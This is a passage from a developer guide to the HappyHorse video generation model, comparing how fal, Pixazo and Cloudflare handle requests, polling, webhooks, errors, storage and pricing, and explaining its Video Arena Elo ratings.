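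fal gives several more specific recommendations:

- Leave out praise such as "stunning" or "masterpiece" and describe something visible, such as wet asphalt or overcast daylight.
- Choose one strong camera or lighting cue, since five tend to cancel one another out.
- If the camera movement is the point of the shot, put it at the end of the prompt, where fal found it had the most effect.
- Describe a visual style in concrete terms. The name of a famous cinematographer alone changed almost nothing.
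- Write in ordinary English sentences. Keyword lists, JSON and Mandarin all gave worse results with the same content.

Longer prompts worked when they had a clear structure. When fal wrote a normal sentence asking for someone to lift a kettle, pour and put it down, the actions merged into one confused movement. The same request worked as a shot list, with a numbered line and time range for each action. For one continuous shot with many details, fal had more success with headed sections for subject, action, setting, camera, lighting and mood.

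Some requests went wrong however fal phrased them. Extreme slow motion came out only moderately slow. A yellow sundress and a striped T-shirt became plain white tops once the children wearing them started running. A short book title appeared correctly in a shop window, but longer signs still came out garbled.

Other advice conflicts with this. On its text-to-video page, fal itself recommends "specific, descriptive prompts", and Evan-dong's templates are much longer than twenty words. Two of them include "hyperrealistic", which is on fal's list of words to drop. The guide deserves more weight because it compares different versions of the same scene, although fal doesn't say how it judged them and has an interest in making the model look easy to use. Evan-dong and fal both recommend numbered shots for a sequence.

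fal tested text-to-video, so its advice about length may not apply equally to the other versions. The guide also has no advice on dialogue or sound, which leaves developers to experiment with the feature that Pixazo advertised as a separate product.

### What a seed can and cannot do

The seed, which sets the model's random starting point, can be any whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647. If the developer doesn't supply one, the system picks one at random.

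The same seed, prompt and settings may not give the same clip every time. Alibaba Cloud warns that a fixed seed "improves reproducibility" but doesn't guarantee identical results. Its warning applies to fal, Pixazo and Cloudflare too, since all three very probably forward requests to Alibaba. Cloudflare nonetheless labels one of its examples "Reproducible Output", and on its text-to-video page, fal recommends setting a seed "for reproducible outputs".

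Alibaba Cloud's only explanation is that generation is "probabilistic". One likely reason is that the model uses random numbers that the seed doesn't control. Another is rounding. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Each order rounds slightly differently, and the differences can grow as the model repeatedly processes its own output. Alibaba could also change the model or its machines without telling anyone.

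A fixed seed still helps when comparing prompts because it removes one source of variation. If a developer changes "slow push-in" to "slow orbit" and keeps the seed, more of the difference between the clips should come from the wording. fal returns the seed with each finished video, so a developer can reuse it after a good result. To keep a particular clip, however, the developer has to save the file.

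### From a product photograph to a vertical clip

Suppose a shop has a photograph of a coffee mug and wants a six-second vertical video for social media. The photograph is a 14 MB landscape image, 4,800 by 3,200 pixels.

Image-to-video is the best choice because the clip should open on the real mug and logo. Text-to-video would generate a different mug. Reference-to-video would make sense if the shop wanted the mug in a new place, such as a campsite, and could accept some risk of the logo changing.

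The shop needs to edit the picture first, because the file is over the 10 MB limit and the clip would also be landscape. A 9:16 crop at full height is 1,800 by 3,200 pixels. The shop can then reduce it to 1,080 by 1,920, which matches the output and makes the file much smaller. If the mug doesn't fit in the crop, the shop can extend the background above and below instead.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
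|---|---|---|
| Image | Cropped JPEG, 1,080 by 1,920 | Makes the clip vertical |
| Resolution | 1080P | Keeps the logo sharp |
| Duration | 6 | The default is 5 |
| Watermark | `false` | Needed on Pixazo and Cloudflare; fal has no such setting |
| Seed | 42 | Any fixed number helps when comparing prompts |

There is no value for the shape, because this version has no such setting. The prompt could be:

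"Steam curls up from the mug as sunlight slides across the table. Slow push-in."

Every part of this prompt describes a change, and the camera movement comes last. A prompt such as "a beautiful white ceramic mug on an oak table" would repeat what is already in the photograph without describing what should happen.

Steam and light are also safe choices for a first attempt because the mug stays still. If the shop asked for the mug to spin, the model would have to invent the back, which the photograph doesn't show. Before publishing the clip, the shop should compare the logo in the last frame with the original and listen to the soundtrack, which the model will have added without instruction.

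## Sending a request and collecting the video

A HappyHorse clip takes minutes to generate, and a connection held open that long may break or time out. Alibaba Cloud therefore accepts only asynchronous jobs, returning a job number first and the video later. A request without the header for asynchronous processing fails with the error "current user api does not support synchronous calls".

The three providers very probably forward requests to Alibaba, so a job usually waits first with the provider and then with Alibaba. The developer sees only the provider's job number and status. fal's software can wait for the video, Pixazo leaves this to the developer's own code, and Cloudflare documents a single call that returns the finished clip.

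The examples below all request the same clip, five seconds of widescreen video at 720P.

### Sending the request through fal

fal supplies a client library, a package of ready-made code that builds the requests and reads the replies. The developer installs `@fal-ai/client` for JavaScript or `fal-client` for Python, creates a key on fal's website and stores it in an environment variable called `FAL_KEY`. The operating system passes environment variables to a program when it starts, so the key stays out of the source code, where somebody might publish it by accident.

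```js
import { fal } from "@fal-ai/client";

const settings = {
  prompt: "A paper boat drifts down a rainy gutter. Slow tracking shot.",
  resolution: "720p",
  aspect_ratio: "16:9",
  duration: 5
};

const finished = await fal.subscribe("alibaba/happy-horse/text-to-video", {
  input: settings,
  onQueueUpdate: (update) => console.log(update.status)
});

const videoUrl = finished.data.video.url;
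```

The `subscribe` call submits the job, checks its status repeatedly and returns when the job has finished. Each check also runs the `onQueueUpdate` function, which prints the status here but could instead update a progress bar.

fal's *Asynchronous Inference* lists three statuses. `IN_QUEUE` comes with the number of requests ahead. `IN_PROGRESS` means that one of fal's machines has taken the job, though for HappyHorse this may include time spent waiting at Alibaba. `COMPLETED` is easy to misread, because fal also gives it to failed jobs and adds an `error` field. Code that reads the status itself has to check for that field before looking for a video.

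The sample response in fal's documentation gives the file type as `image/png`. This is presumably left over from an image model, so tests shouldn't expect it.

`subscribe` is fine for a script but fragile on a server, because a restart during a job interrupts the wait for the result. `fal.queue.submit` instead returns a `request_id` immediately. The program saves this ID in its database, and any other program with the same key can later call `fal.queue.status` and `fal.queue.result` to collect the clip.

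A developer can also limit how long `subscribe` waits. The limit is in milliseconds in the JavaScript library and in seconds in the Python library, so a value of 600 means 0.6 seconds in JavaScript and ten minutes in Python. When the limit passes, the library stops waiting, but the job may continue on fal's side, so submitting it again could mean paying for two clips. Cancelling is reliable only while the job is still queued, because a job in progress may run to the end.

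Programs in other languages can send plain HTTP requests with the header `Authorization: Key` followed by the key. fal's sample command for HappyHorse uses the direct address, `fal.run`, which keeps the connection open until the clip is ready. For jobs this long, `queue.fal.run` is better. It accepts the same settings and returns a job number, and fal automatically retries some failures only for queued jobs.

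### Sending the request through Pixazo

Pixazo documents plain HTTP requests instead of a client library. The key goes in a header called `Ocp-Apim-Subscription-Key`:

```
POST /happy-horse-1-0/v1/generateHappyhorseT2VRequest
Host: gateway.pixazo.ai
Content-Type: application/json
Ocp-Apim-Subscription-Key: YOUR_KEY

{
  "prompt": "A paper boat drifts down a rainy gutter. Slow tracking shot.",
  "resolution": "720P",
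  "ratio": "16:9",
  "duration": 5
}
```

Pixazo returns the code 202, which means it has accepted the job, along with a `request_id`, the status `QUEUED` and a `polling_url`. The program should save the `request_id` before doing anything else, since there is no documented way to find the clip without it.

It then polls, which means requesting the `polling_url` repeatedly with the same key. Pixazo recommends doing so every 5 to 10 seconds:

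```js
let job;
do {
  await new Promise((done) => setTimeout(done, 10000));
  const reply = await fetch(pollingUrl, { headers });
  job = await reply.json();
} while (job.status === "QUEUED" || job.status === "PROCESSING");
```

| Status | Meaning | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| `QUEUED` | Pixazo has accepted the job | Wait |
| `PROCESSING` | The model is working on it | Wait |
| `COMPLETED` | The video is ready | Download the first address in `output.media_url` |
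| `FAILED` | The job failed | Read the `error` field |
| `ERROR` | Pixazo's system failed | Read the `error` field, then perhaps try again |

A working version of the loop above should also give up after a set time and keep polling if a status check fails, because a lost connection doesn't mean the job has failed. Polling faster than Pixazo recommends would gain little, because Alibaba Cloud suggests a 15-second interval to its own customers and Pixazo can't report that a clip is ready until Alibaba does.

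Pixazo's text-to-video version takes a flat request body. The other three versions require the prompt and files inside an `input` object and the remaining settings inside a `parameters` object. Each version also has its own address, so a developer who adds image-to-video later has to change the address and restructure the request as well as add a picture.

### Sending the request through Cloudflare

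At launch, the request had to come from a Worker, a program that runs on Cloudflare's network. The developer adds an AI "binding" to the Worker's configuration file, which gives the code an object called `env.AI`. The code needs no API key because the Worker already belongs to a Cloudflare account.

```js
const response = await env.AI.run(
  "alibaba/hh1-t2v",
  {
    prompt: "A paper boat drifts down a rainy gutter. Slow tracking shot.",
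    resolution: "720P",
    ratio: "16:9",
    duration: 5
  },
  { gateway: { id: "default" } }
);

const videoUrl = response.result.video;
```

The last argument, which Cloudflare's April documentation included in every HappyHorse example, specifies the gateway that logs and bills the request. If it is set to `default`, Cloudflare creates a gateway the first time the account needs one. The later page omits the argument because Cloudflare now automatically uses the default gateway for other companies' models. The argument is still useful for a team that keeps a separate gateway for each project.

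The equivalent HTTP call works from any computer, but Cloudflare's *Changelog* dates it to 21 May, more than three weeks after the launch. It needs the account number and a Cloudflare API token:

```
POST /client/v4/accounts/YOUR_ACCOUNT_ID/ai/run
Host: api.cloudflare.com
Authorization: Bearer YOUR_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "model": "alibaba/hh1-t2v",
  "input": {
    "prompt": "A paper boat drifts down a rainy gutter. Slow tracking shot.",
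    "resolution": "720P",
    "ratio": "16:9",
    "duration": 5
  }
}
```

In both cases Cloudflare's sample response contains a `state` of `Completed` and the video's address in `result.video`. The HappyHorse pages don't list any other states, so the code should treat anything except `Completed` as a failure and log the whole response.

This is the shortest code of the three, but the connection must stay open for the whole job. The HappyHorse pages list no time limit, and no job number for collecting a clip after the connection breaks. A developer who loses a response can check the gateway's log, which stores responses by default, but the response may not be there if the call broke off early. It is safer to make the call from a background task than while a visitor waits for a web page to load.

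The gateway can cache a response and reuse it for an identical request, but Cloudflare's HappyHorse pages don't specify whether this applies to video. If it does, repeating a request could return the earlier video instead of a new one. Cloudflare's *Workers Bindings* lists a `skipCache` option, which is worth setting when someone wants a second attempt at the same prompt.

### Whose Alibaba account Cloudflare uses

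Most Cloudflare customers probably don't need their own Alibaba account, although `BYOK` ("bring your own key") in Cloudflare's sample responses, taken literally, suggests they do.

Cloudflare uses the supplier key sent with the request if there is one, and otherwise any key the customer has stored in the gateway. If it finds neither, it uses its own account with the supplier and deducts the cost from the customer's Cloudflare credits. Cloudflare also tells developers that they don't have to supply a key when they call outside models from a Worker. `BYOK` most likely appears because whoever ran the examples had an Alibaba key stored in the gateway.

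The value in a real response is still worth checking because it shows who will send the bill. `BYOK` means the job ran on the customer's own Alibaba account. If a team sees `BYOK` but expected to pay with Cloudflare credits, somebody has probably stored a key.

Customers can also make the opposite mistake by giving the Alibaba key the wrong name. A gateway can hold several keys under different names, but Cloudflare uses only the one named `default` for calls from a Worker. If the Alibaba key has another name, Cloudflare ignores it without an error and charges the customer's credits. Since 14 September, a gateway setting called "Require provider credentials" has prevented the charge by rejecting the request.

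Alibaba Cloud rejects calls in which the key and the address belong to different regions, so anyone who brings a key may want to ask Cloudflare which region it uses.

### Webhooks instead of polling

With a webhook, the provider notifies the developer's server when the job finishes, so the program doesn't have to keep checking. This makes little difference for one clip. But without a webhook, a program that generates a thousand clips, each taking two minutes, would send about 12,000 status requests if it checked each job every ten seconds.

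On Pixazo, the developer adds an `X-Webhook-URL` header with an address on their own server to the original request. Pixazo then sends that address the same information that polling would have returned. It rejects addresses that don't use HTTPS. It also expects a response within a few seconds, so the server should acknowledge the message before downloading the video.

The same message can arrive twice. If the server's acknowledgement gets lost on the way back, Pixazo has no confirmation that the first delivery worked and may send the message again. If the shop's program posts each finished clip to social media, it would post the same advertisement twice unless it had a safeguard.

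Both messages carry the same `request_id`, which lets the program avoid posting the clip twice. When the first message arrives, the program records the ID as finished and posts the clip. When the second arrives, the program finds the ID already recorded and only acknowledges the message. The database should require each ID to be unique, because two copies arriving at nearly the same moment could both pass a simple check.

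Pixazo also has a `sync` mode, which sends progress messages before the final one. All of these messages carry the same `request_id`, so a program that checks for duplicates by `request_id` alone would discard the final message and never collect the video. The program has to ignore `QUEUED` and `PROCESSING` messages and record the `request_id` only when it receives a final status.

Pixazo doesn't document any signature that proves a message is genuine, so a program can request the job's status from Pixazo with its own key before acting on the message. It should also poll for any job that has gone unusually long without a message, since Pixazo may stop sending messages to a server that keeps failing.

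fal's webhooks work much the same way. The developer passes a `webhookUrl` when submitting the job, and the message has the status `OK` or `ERROR`, which differ from the queue's own statuses. fal allows 15 seconds for the first delivery, then retries up to ten times over two hours. It signs its messages and publishes the network addresses that they come from. Cloudflare's HappyHorse pages don't mention webhooks.

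### How failures show up

| Problem | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input file out of reach | 422, `file_download_error` | No specific code | Not documented |
| Prompt too long | 422, `sequence_too_long` | Cut without warning | Limit documented, error not |
| Balance too low | Not in the error lists | 402 | Not documented |
| Too many requests | Job waits in the queue; 429 on direct calls | 429 | Not documented |
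| Refused prompt | 422, `content_policy_violation` | No specific code | Not documented |
| Rejected key | Not in the error lists | 401 | 401 since October, for a customer's supplier key |

fal's column comes from fal's *Model Errors* and fal's *Request Errors*, which cover all its models. fal warns that some endpoints don't follow the format yet, so HappyHorse may not match it exactly.

Every version except text-to-video takes files, and the server that fetches them can't reach a picture stored on the developer's own computer or behind a login. Pixazo accepts jobs before processing them, so the problem will probably appear later as `FAILED` or `ERROR`. fal's upload function, `fal.storage.upload`, avoids most of these failures by putting the file on fal's servers and returning a usable URL.

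Pixazo shortens a prompt that is over its limit without returning an error, and the developer still pays for the clip. fal and Cloudflare should reject a text-to-video prompt that is over their limit. The simplest protection is to count the characters before sending the prompt.

**Payment and rate limits.** A 402 from Pixazo means the wallet balance is too low, and retrying won't help until somebody adds money. A 429 means requests are arriving too fast, so the program should wait before retrying and double the delay each time. Pixazo doesn't publish the limit in its API documentation. Until 6 October, the HTTP API for Cloudflare's gateway sometimes returned a 402 when a supplier had rejected a key.

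**Refused prompts.** When a prompt sent through fal is refused, the refusal may come from fal's own filter or from the company that hosts the model. fal notes that some hosts are stricter than others, so an account with permission to turn off fal's filter could still be refused by Alibaba's. fal marks this error as not retryable, so resending the same prompt is pointless. Pixazo has no separate status for refusals, so the text in the `error` field is the only way to identify one. Cloudflare applies its gateway's guardrails to calls through its HTTP API but doesn't describe any filtering specific to HappyHorse.

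Requests that fail because of a temporary fault are worth retrying, and fal and Cloudflare can do this automatically. fal retries up to ten times when a machine is unavailable, a request times out or a connection fails. Cloudflare's gateway can make up to five attempts if the customer sets a retry policy. On Pixazo, the developer has to write the retry code.

Retrying the original request risks creating a second job, because the connection may have dropped after Pixazo accepted the first one but before the `request_id` arrived. The documentation doesn't describe a way to mark the two requests as the same. Repeating a status check is always safe.

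### Who pays for a failed job

Pixazo promises not to charge for jobs that end in `ERROR`, its status for a system failure. It makes no such promise for `FAILED`, which presumably covers refused prompts and unusable files. Alibaba probably doesn't charge Pixazo for these, since Alibaba Cloud bases its bills on usage figures that count only successful results. Pixazo may pass on the saving, but a developer would have to compare their wallet balance before and after a `FAILED` job to find out.

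fal is more explicit. It bills for successful outputs and never for server errors, meaning any code of 500 or above, or for time in the queue. However, fal may charge for an invalid input, code 422, if a machine had already spent processing time on it. A prompt that fal refuses immediately should cost nothing. One refused after Alibaba has generated the video is less certain.

fal's guarantee about server errors covers only some errors at Alibaba's end. It covers code 500, which fal uses when an outside service is unavailable, but not code 400, which fal uses when communication with that service goes wrong. The general rule about successful outputs should still protect the customer.

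Cloudflare's HappyHorse pages and billing documentation contain no rule on failed jobs. Cloudflare passes on suppliers' prices without a markup, so customers should pay nothing for a failure that Alibaba doesn't bill, but this is an inference from the pricing, and Cloudflare hasn't committed to it in those pages.

### Saving the finished video

All three providers return a link to the video, and the program should download the file as soon as it has the link. Alibaba's own links last only 24 hours, after which Alibaba Cloud deletes the video.

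By default, fal keeps its own copy of the video for at least seven days. The `X-Fal-Object-Lifecycle-Preference` header overrides this default. According to fal's *Data Retention & Storage*, a value of 3,600 seconds keeps a file for one hour, and `null` keeps it indefinitely. Nobody can recover a file after it expires.

Pixazo's links also lead to a copy outside Alibaba, but its API documentation gives no lifetime for them. Cloudflare doesn't give one either. The addresses in its samples contain the word `catalog` and file names such as `simple-text-to-video.mp4`, so they probably lead to copies made for the documentation, and a real response could contain a link to Alibaba's storage instead. On both services, it is safer to assume that the link will stop working after a day.

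The program should store the file under its `request_id`, or on Cloudflare under a number that the program assigns, and check that the download is complete before marking the job as finished. A website that shows the clip should use this saved copy, because a link to the provider's copy would work during testing and then fail days later.

### Moving from one provider to another

| | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
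|---|---|---|---|
| Model or endpoint | `alibaba/happy-horse/text-to-video` | `generateHappyhorseT2VRequest` | `alibaba/hh1-t2v` |
| Key over HTTP | `Authorization: Key` | `Ocp-Apim-Subscription-Key` | `Authorization: Bearer` |
| Resolution | `720p` | `720P` | `720P` |
| Shape setting | `aspect_ratio` | `ratio` | `ratio` |
| Waiting | Library, polling or webhook | Polling or webhook | One long call |
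| Sign of success | `COMPLETED` without an `error` | `COMPLETED` | `Completed` |
| Video address | `video.url` | `output.media_url[0]` | `result.video` |

The easiest way to prepare to switch providers is to keep these differences inside one function, such as `makeClip`. The rest of the program calls it with a prompt and settings and gets back a saved file, so only the code inside the function has to change. The function should also translate each provider's errors into a few shared categories, such as "try again later", "change the prompt" and "add money".

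Moving to or from Cloudflare takes the most work because it handles the wait for a video differently. A program written for Pixazo relies on receiving a job number within seconds. On Cloudflare, the developer would have to create that number and run the long call in the background.

The paper boat request is a poor test for switching providers because its widescreen format and five-second length are the defaults on fal and Pixazo. If the new provider ignored a misnamed setting, the clip would still look right. A request for a vertical four-second clip at 720P would reveal the mistake at once.

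Job numbers don't carry over either, so the old key has to stay active until the last job under it has finished and the program has downloaded the video.

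## Working out the cost

HappyHorse has no flat price per clip. Providers charge for each second of video, and a second at 1080P costs more than a second at 720P. The basic estimate is:

cost = length in seconds × rate for the resolution × number of attempts

An attempt counts toward the cost whenever the model returns a video, even a useless one. Jobs that fail outright are mostly free, apart from the exceptions in the previous section.

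### The launch rates

At launch, fal charged $0.14 a second at 720P and $0.28 at 1080P, so a five-second clip cost $0.70 or $1.40. In early May, Pixazo listed $0.14 and $0.24 for text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video, and $0.02 a second more for video editing. Cloudflare showed its price only in the customer dashboard, so developers needed an account to see it.

None of these rates drops for longer clips. WaveSpeedAI, which charges the same rates as fal, says it has no per-request fee, so three five-second clips cost the same as one 15-second clip.

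### Alibaba's own price and the providers' margins

Alibaba's Model Studio charged $0.14 to $0.24 per second of output, depending on the resolution, according to *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*, a guide for AI video creators. This guide is a second-hand source, but other companies' prices support it. MindStudio's *HappyHorse 1.0* names Alibaba Cloud as the supplier and lists the same range. The reseller getimg also charged $0.14 and $0.24, according to its page *HappyHorse 1 API*.

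The more expensive resellers provide better evidence. AI/ML API charged $0.182 and $0.312, exactly 30% more than $0.14 and $0.24. Segmind's *HappyHorse 1.0 Pricing* lists $0.175 and $0.30, exactly 25% more, while another Segmind page lists $0.2002 and $0.3432, exactly 43% more. These odd numbers make sense if both companies added a percentage to $0.14 and $0.24.

By that measure, Pixazo added no margin, while fal added none at 720P and about 17% at 1080P. fal may not have set its 1080P price independently, since WaveSpeedAI, Atlas Cloud and Replicate also charged $0.28. Alibaba may have given some resellers a different price list, or the companies may have matched one another.

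Cloudflare adds no markup but charges a 5% fee on credits. If its supplier price was the same as Model Studio's, its rates including the fee were about $0.147 and $0.252 a second.

Buying from Alibaba directly could be cheaper for a while. DataNorth's *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0* mentions a 10% introductory discount on Model Studio, and on 18 May Alibaba Cloud advertised 20% off. If the larger discount applied to the full list price, the rates fell to $0.112 and $0.192.

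### A project with drafts and finals

Suppose a team makes 20 drafts of 5 seconds each at 720P, then 3 finals of 15 seconds each at 1080P. The drafts total 100 seconds and the finals total 45.

| | Drafts | Finals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | $14.00 | $12.60 | $26.60 |
| Pixazo | $14.00 | $10.80 | $24.80 |
| Cloudflare, estimated | $14.70 | $11.34 | $26.04 |
| Model Studio with 20% off, estimated | $11.20 | $8.64 | $19.84 |

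The $1.80 gap between fal and Pixazo comes entirely from the finals. For a project of this size, it is too small to be a reason to choose one provider over the other. For a company generating a thousand 15-second clips at 1080P, the gap would be $600.

### The cost of a usable clip

The totals above assume that every final comes out right the first time, which is optimistic. Drafts help a team improve the prompt, but the 1080P version is a new generation and may turn out differently. If the team keeps only one attempt in three or four, each usable clip costs three or four times as much:

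| Clip | Every attempt kept | One in three kept | One in four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds at 720P, fal or Pixazo | $0.70 | $2.10 | $2.80 |
| 15 seconds at 1080P, Pixazo | $3.60 | $10.80 | $14.40 |
| 15 seconds at 1080P, fal | $4.20 | $12.60 | $16.80 |

If one in three finals is kept, the whole project costs $51.80 on fal and $46.40 on Pixazo. If one in four is kept, it costs $64.40 on fal and $57.20 on Pixazo.

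These figures are averages, so a particular clip can cost much more. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. The team needs six attempts for a better than 90% chance of getting at least one good clip, which means setting aside $25.20 for each final 15-second clip on fal.

In Segmind's pricing example, an agency generates 15 previews and 5 finals a week for $20.63. Segmind describes the monthly result as "80 production-ready videos" for about $82.50, but 60 of those are previews. The agency has 20 finished videos, at about $4.13 each rather than the $1.03 you get by dividing by 80.

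Shorter shots can reduce the waste. Suppose each five-second stretch has a 70% chance of being good, independently of the others. Only about 34% of 15-second clips would be good throughout, and a usable one would cost about $12 at fal's 1080P rate. Three separate five-second clips would cost about $6 in total, because the team would regenerate only the bad ones. The saving may be smaller in practice, since the clips also have to match one another.

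### Defaults and billing rules that raise the price

If the team in the example forgot to override the default resolution of 1080P, its twenty drafts would cost $24 on Pixazo or $28 on fal instead of $14. The mistake is easy to miss because the videos look better. A program can prevent it by specifying the resolution in every request and calculating the expected price before sending it.

A developer who edits a video may pay for the length of both the input and the output. In the sample response in Alibaba Cloud's editing reference, the input and output are each 6.62 seconds long, and the field used for billing contains their sum, 13.24 seconds. For text-to-video, the same field contains only the length of the output.

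Whether resellers pass this on is less clear:

- Pixazo's documentation mentions separate figures for input and output seconds but doesn't specify which ones it charges for. It probably charges for both. If Alibaba bills Pixazo for both at $0.14, each output second costs Pixazo $0.28, and charging $0.16 for it would lose money.
- fal's rates of $0.14 and $0.28 are for "video you generated" with text-to-video, and don't settle how it bills editing.
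- Runware, another reseller, may charge for both, according to *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*.
- ModelsLab's *Happyhorse-1.0-Video-Edit* has rates of $0.35 and $0.70 per generated second, two and a half times fal's rates for text-to-video. ModelsLab may have built the input seconds into the price.

A 15-second edit at 1080P on Pixazo would cost $3.90 if Pixazo bills only for the output and $7.80 if it also bills for the input. A source longer than 15 seconds shouldn't raise the cost, because Pixazo describes the input figure as the length "actually processed". The cheapest way to find out which applies is to edit a three-second clip at 720P and check the wallet, where the charge should be $0.48 for the output alone or $0.96 for both.

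Pixazo advertised 30% off HappyHorse at launch, but the blog post with the offer listed per-image prices, which can't apply to a video model. A 30% discount on the video rates would reduce the cost of the example project to $17.36. That figure isn't a safe basis for a budget, because Pixazo's API price table showed no discount in early May. By June, the price cells in Pixazo's documentation were blank, so new customers had to find the current rate elsewhere.

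Pixazo's $5 credit on a first payment covers seven five-second drafts at 720P. The reseller Atlas Cloud claims in *HappyHorse 1.0 API Pricing* that its $1 sign-up credit covers a five-second clip at 1080P, but that clip costs $1.40 at its listed rate.

### Resellers and rival models

In the first months, fal and Pixazo were among the cheaper resellers. The last column shows the cost of the same twenty drafts and three finals.

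| | 720P per second | 1080P per second | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixazo, getimg | $0.14 | $0.24 | $24.80 |
| fal, WaveSpeedAI, Atlas Cloud | $0.14 | $0.28 | $26.60 |
| Kie | About $0.155 | About $0.265 | About $27.43 |
| Segmind, lower listing | $0.175 | $0.30 | $31.00 |
| AI/ML API | $0.182 | $0.312 | $32.24 |
| Segmind, higher listing | $0.2002 | $0.3432 | $35.46 |

Atlas Cloud converted the Kie figures from Kie's credits. Kie charges less than fal at 1080P but more at 720P, so it is more expensive for this project, where most of the seconds are 720P drafts.

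Atlas Cloud also found a lower price in Alibaba's own Qwen app, where a 15-second clip at 1080P cost about $1.14 with the largest credit pack, compared with $4.20 on fal. The offer was limited to China, the credits expired after 90 days, and the app had no documented API, so it could not replace a developer account.

Comparisons with rival models are less reliable, because the available figures come from companies that sell HappyHorse, not from the rivals' own price lists. For 1080P with sound, Segmind priced Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 Pro at $0.336 a second and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 at about $0.24. At those prices, HappyHorse cost 17% less than Kling and 17% more than Seedance on fal, and about the same as Seedance on Pixazo.

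HappyHorse's price includes sound, whereas Segmind puts the surcharge for it at 50% for Kling 3.0 Pro and 100% for Google's Veo 3.1. Without sound, Kling would cost about $0.224 a second, less than HappyHorse at either provider's 1080P rate. The included audio is therefore of little value to a customer who plans to replace the soundtrack.

Atlas Cloud listed the faster version of Seedance 2.0 at $0.022 a second, so the project's 100 seconds of drafts would cost $2.20 instead of $14. Drafts made this way could help a team choose between ideas for a scene, but a prompt that works well on Seedance may not work on HappyHorse.

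### How prices changed after the launch

The price of 1080P fell sharply with the next version, while 720P stayed the same. fal's *Happy Horse 1.1 Text to Video* lists $0.14 a second at 720P and $0.18 at 1080P. Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V* lists the same rates, this time on a public page. It also lists a default rate of $0.18, so a request that omits the resolution presumably costs the same as 1080P.

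| | 1.0 on fal | 1.0 on Pixazo | 1.1 on fal or Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | $26.60 | $24.80 | $22.10 |
| Same project, one final in four kept | $64.40 | $57.20 | $46.40 |
| Original project with drafts also at 1080P | $40.60 | $34.80 | $26.10 |

On Cloudflare the 5% credit fee would raise the first figure in the last column to about $23.21.

The new rates give teams less reason to draft at 720P. On fal this used to halve the price of a draft, but with version 1.1 it saves only 22%. A team can now generate everything at 1080P for $26.10, slightly less than the original project cost on fal with 720P drafts. A good 1080P draft can also be used as is, if it is long enough.

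Existing customers don't get the lower price automatically, because each version has its own endpoint. In October fal still listed 1080P video at $0.28 a second through the version 1.0 endpoint, `alibaba/happy-horse/text-to-video`, which is ten cents a second more than through `alibaba/happy-horse/v1.1/text-to-video`.

Some sellers charged less. In June OpenRouter's *HappyHorse 1.0* listed the older model at $0.0988, presumably per second, with no resolution given beside the price. In August the AI video company Pika offered version 1.1 at $0.098 and $0.126, 30% below fal and Cloudflare. The example project would cost $15.47 at Pika.

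The standard version of HappyWan, Alibaba's next video model, costs 0.3 yuan a second at 480P, 0.6 at 720P and 1.2 at 1080P, according to *阿里发布视频大模型HappyWan* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技 on 8 December. The project would cost 114 yuan, or about $16.76 at the exchange rate of 6.80 yuan to the dollar that Atlas Cloud used in May. Making the drafts at 480P would reduce this to 84 yuan, or about $12.35.

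At that exchange rate, HappyWan's 1080P price is about $0.18 a second, almost the same as HappyHorse 1.1's. Its 720P price is about $0.09 a second, more than a third below HappyHorse 1.1's, so making drafts at 720P is worthwhile again. These are prices in China, and customers elsewhere may pay more.

HappyWan can also generate a 45-second clip in a single run, which costs 54 yuan at 1080P. If a team keeps one attempt in four, each usable clip costs 216 yuan, or nearly $32.

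## Judging quality, speed and early developer use

There is plenty of evidence about how HappyHorse-1.0's clips look, but much less about how quickly and reliably the API returns them. Most of the evidence on visual quality comes from the Video Arena, the Artificial Analysis site where the model first appeared.

### How votes become a score

Artificial Analysis uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the ratings that best fit all the evaluators' blind choices between pairs of clips. It reports the ratings on the Elo scale, best known from chess.

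Only the gap between two ratings matters. It predicts how often the higher-rated model should win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

Equal ratings mean 50% each. A gap of 100 points means 64% for the stronger model, and a gap of 400 means 91%.

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the rules as they stood in early December. The clips are ten seconds long and widescreen. Evaluators must play each one for at least eight seconds, and the company asks them to wear headphones when there is sound. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and if an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards every vote from that session.

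Anyone can still vote on the site, but public votes no longer count. The rules may have been looser in April, when fal described the voters only as "users".

### The launch scores

In its launch release, fal reported a rating of 1333 for text-to-video and 1392 for image-to-video, both without sound. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was second in text-to-video, with 1273 on 8 April. A gap of 60 points works out as follows:

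1 / (1 + 10^(−60 / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.708) = 0.586

Evaluators can therefore be expected to prefer HappyHorse to Seedance in about 59 out of 100 comparisons. That was enough for first place, but anyone comparing only a few clips could easily have preferred Seedance.

fal's text-to-video figure was probably out of date. *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on the developer site dev.to, records a rating of 1355 on 8 April, almost three weeks before the release, with a margin of error of 11 points and 5,062 samples. By June the rating was 1357, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and Seedance was still at 1273. The gap of 84 points raises HappyHorse's expected share to 62%.

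### What the votes leave out

A vote records which clip won but not by how much. A clip with a deformed hand loses one vote, the same as a good clip that is slightly duller than its rival. Developers therefore can't use the rating to estimate how many clips will be good enough to publish, which largely determines the real cost.

fal's two launch scores cover only two of the model's four versions, leaving out video editing and reference-to-video. Artificial Analysis rates video editing separately. Under the current rules, the clips are 10 seconds long, so the votes don't show whether a face or a room stays consistent through HappyHorse's maximum of 15 seconds.

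The clips that voters judged for the 1392 score were probably below 1080p, the more expensive resolution. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* listed 1080p clips as a coming improvement for silent image-to-video.

Dora (2026), writing for the reseller WaveSpeedAI, points out that Elo doesn't measure reliability, including batch runs, uptime and delays under load. If a model refuses some of the editing prompts, Artificial Analysis rates it only on those it completed and adds a note, so refusals may not lower its score.

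### Scores with sound and later rankings

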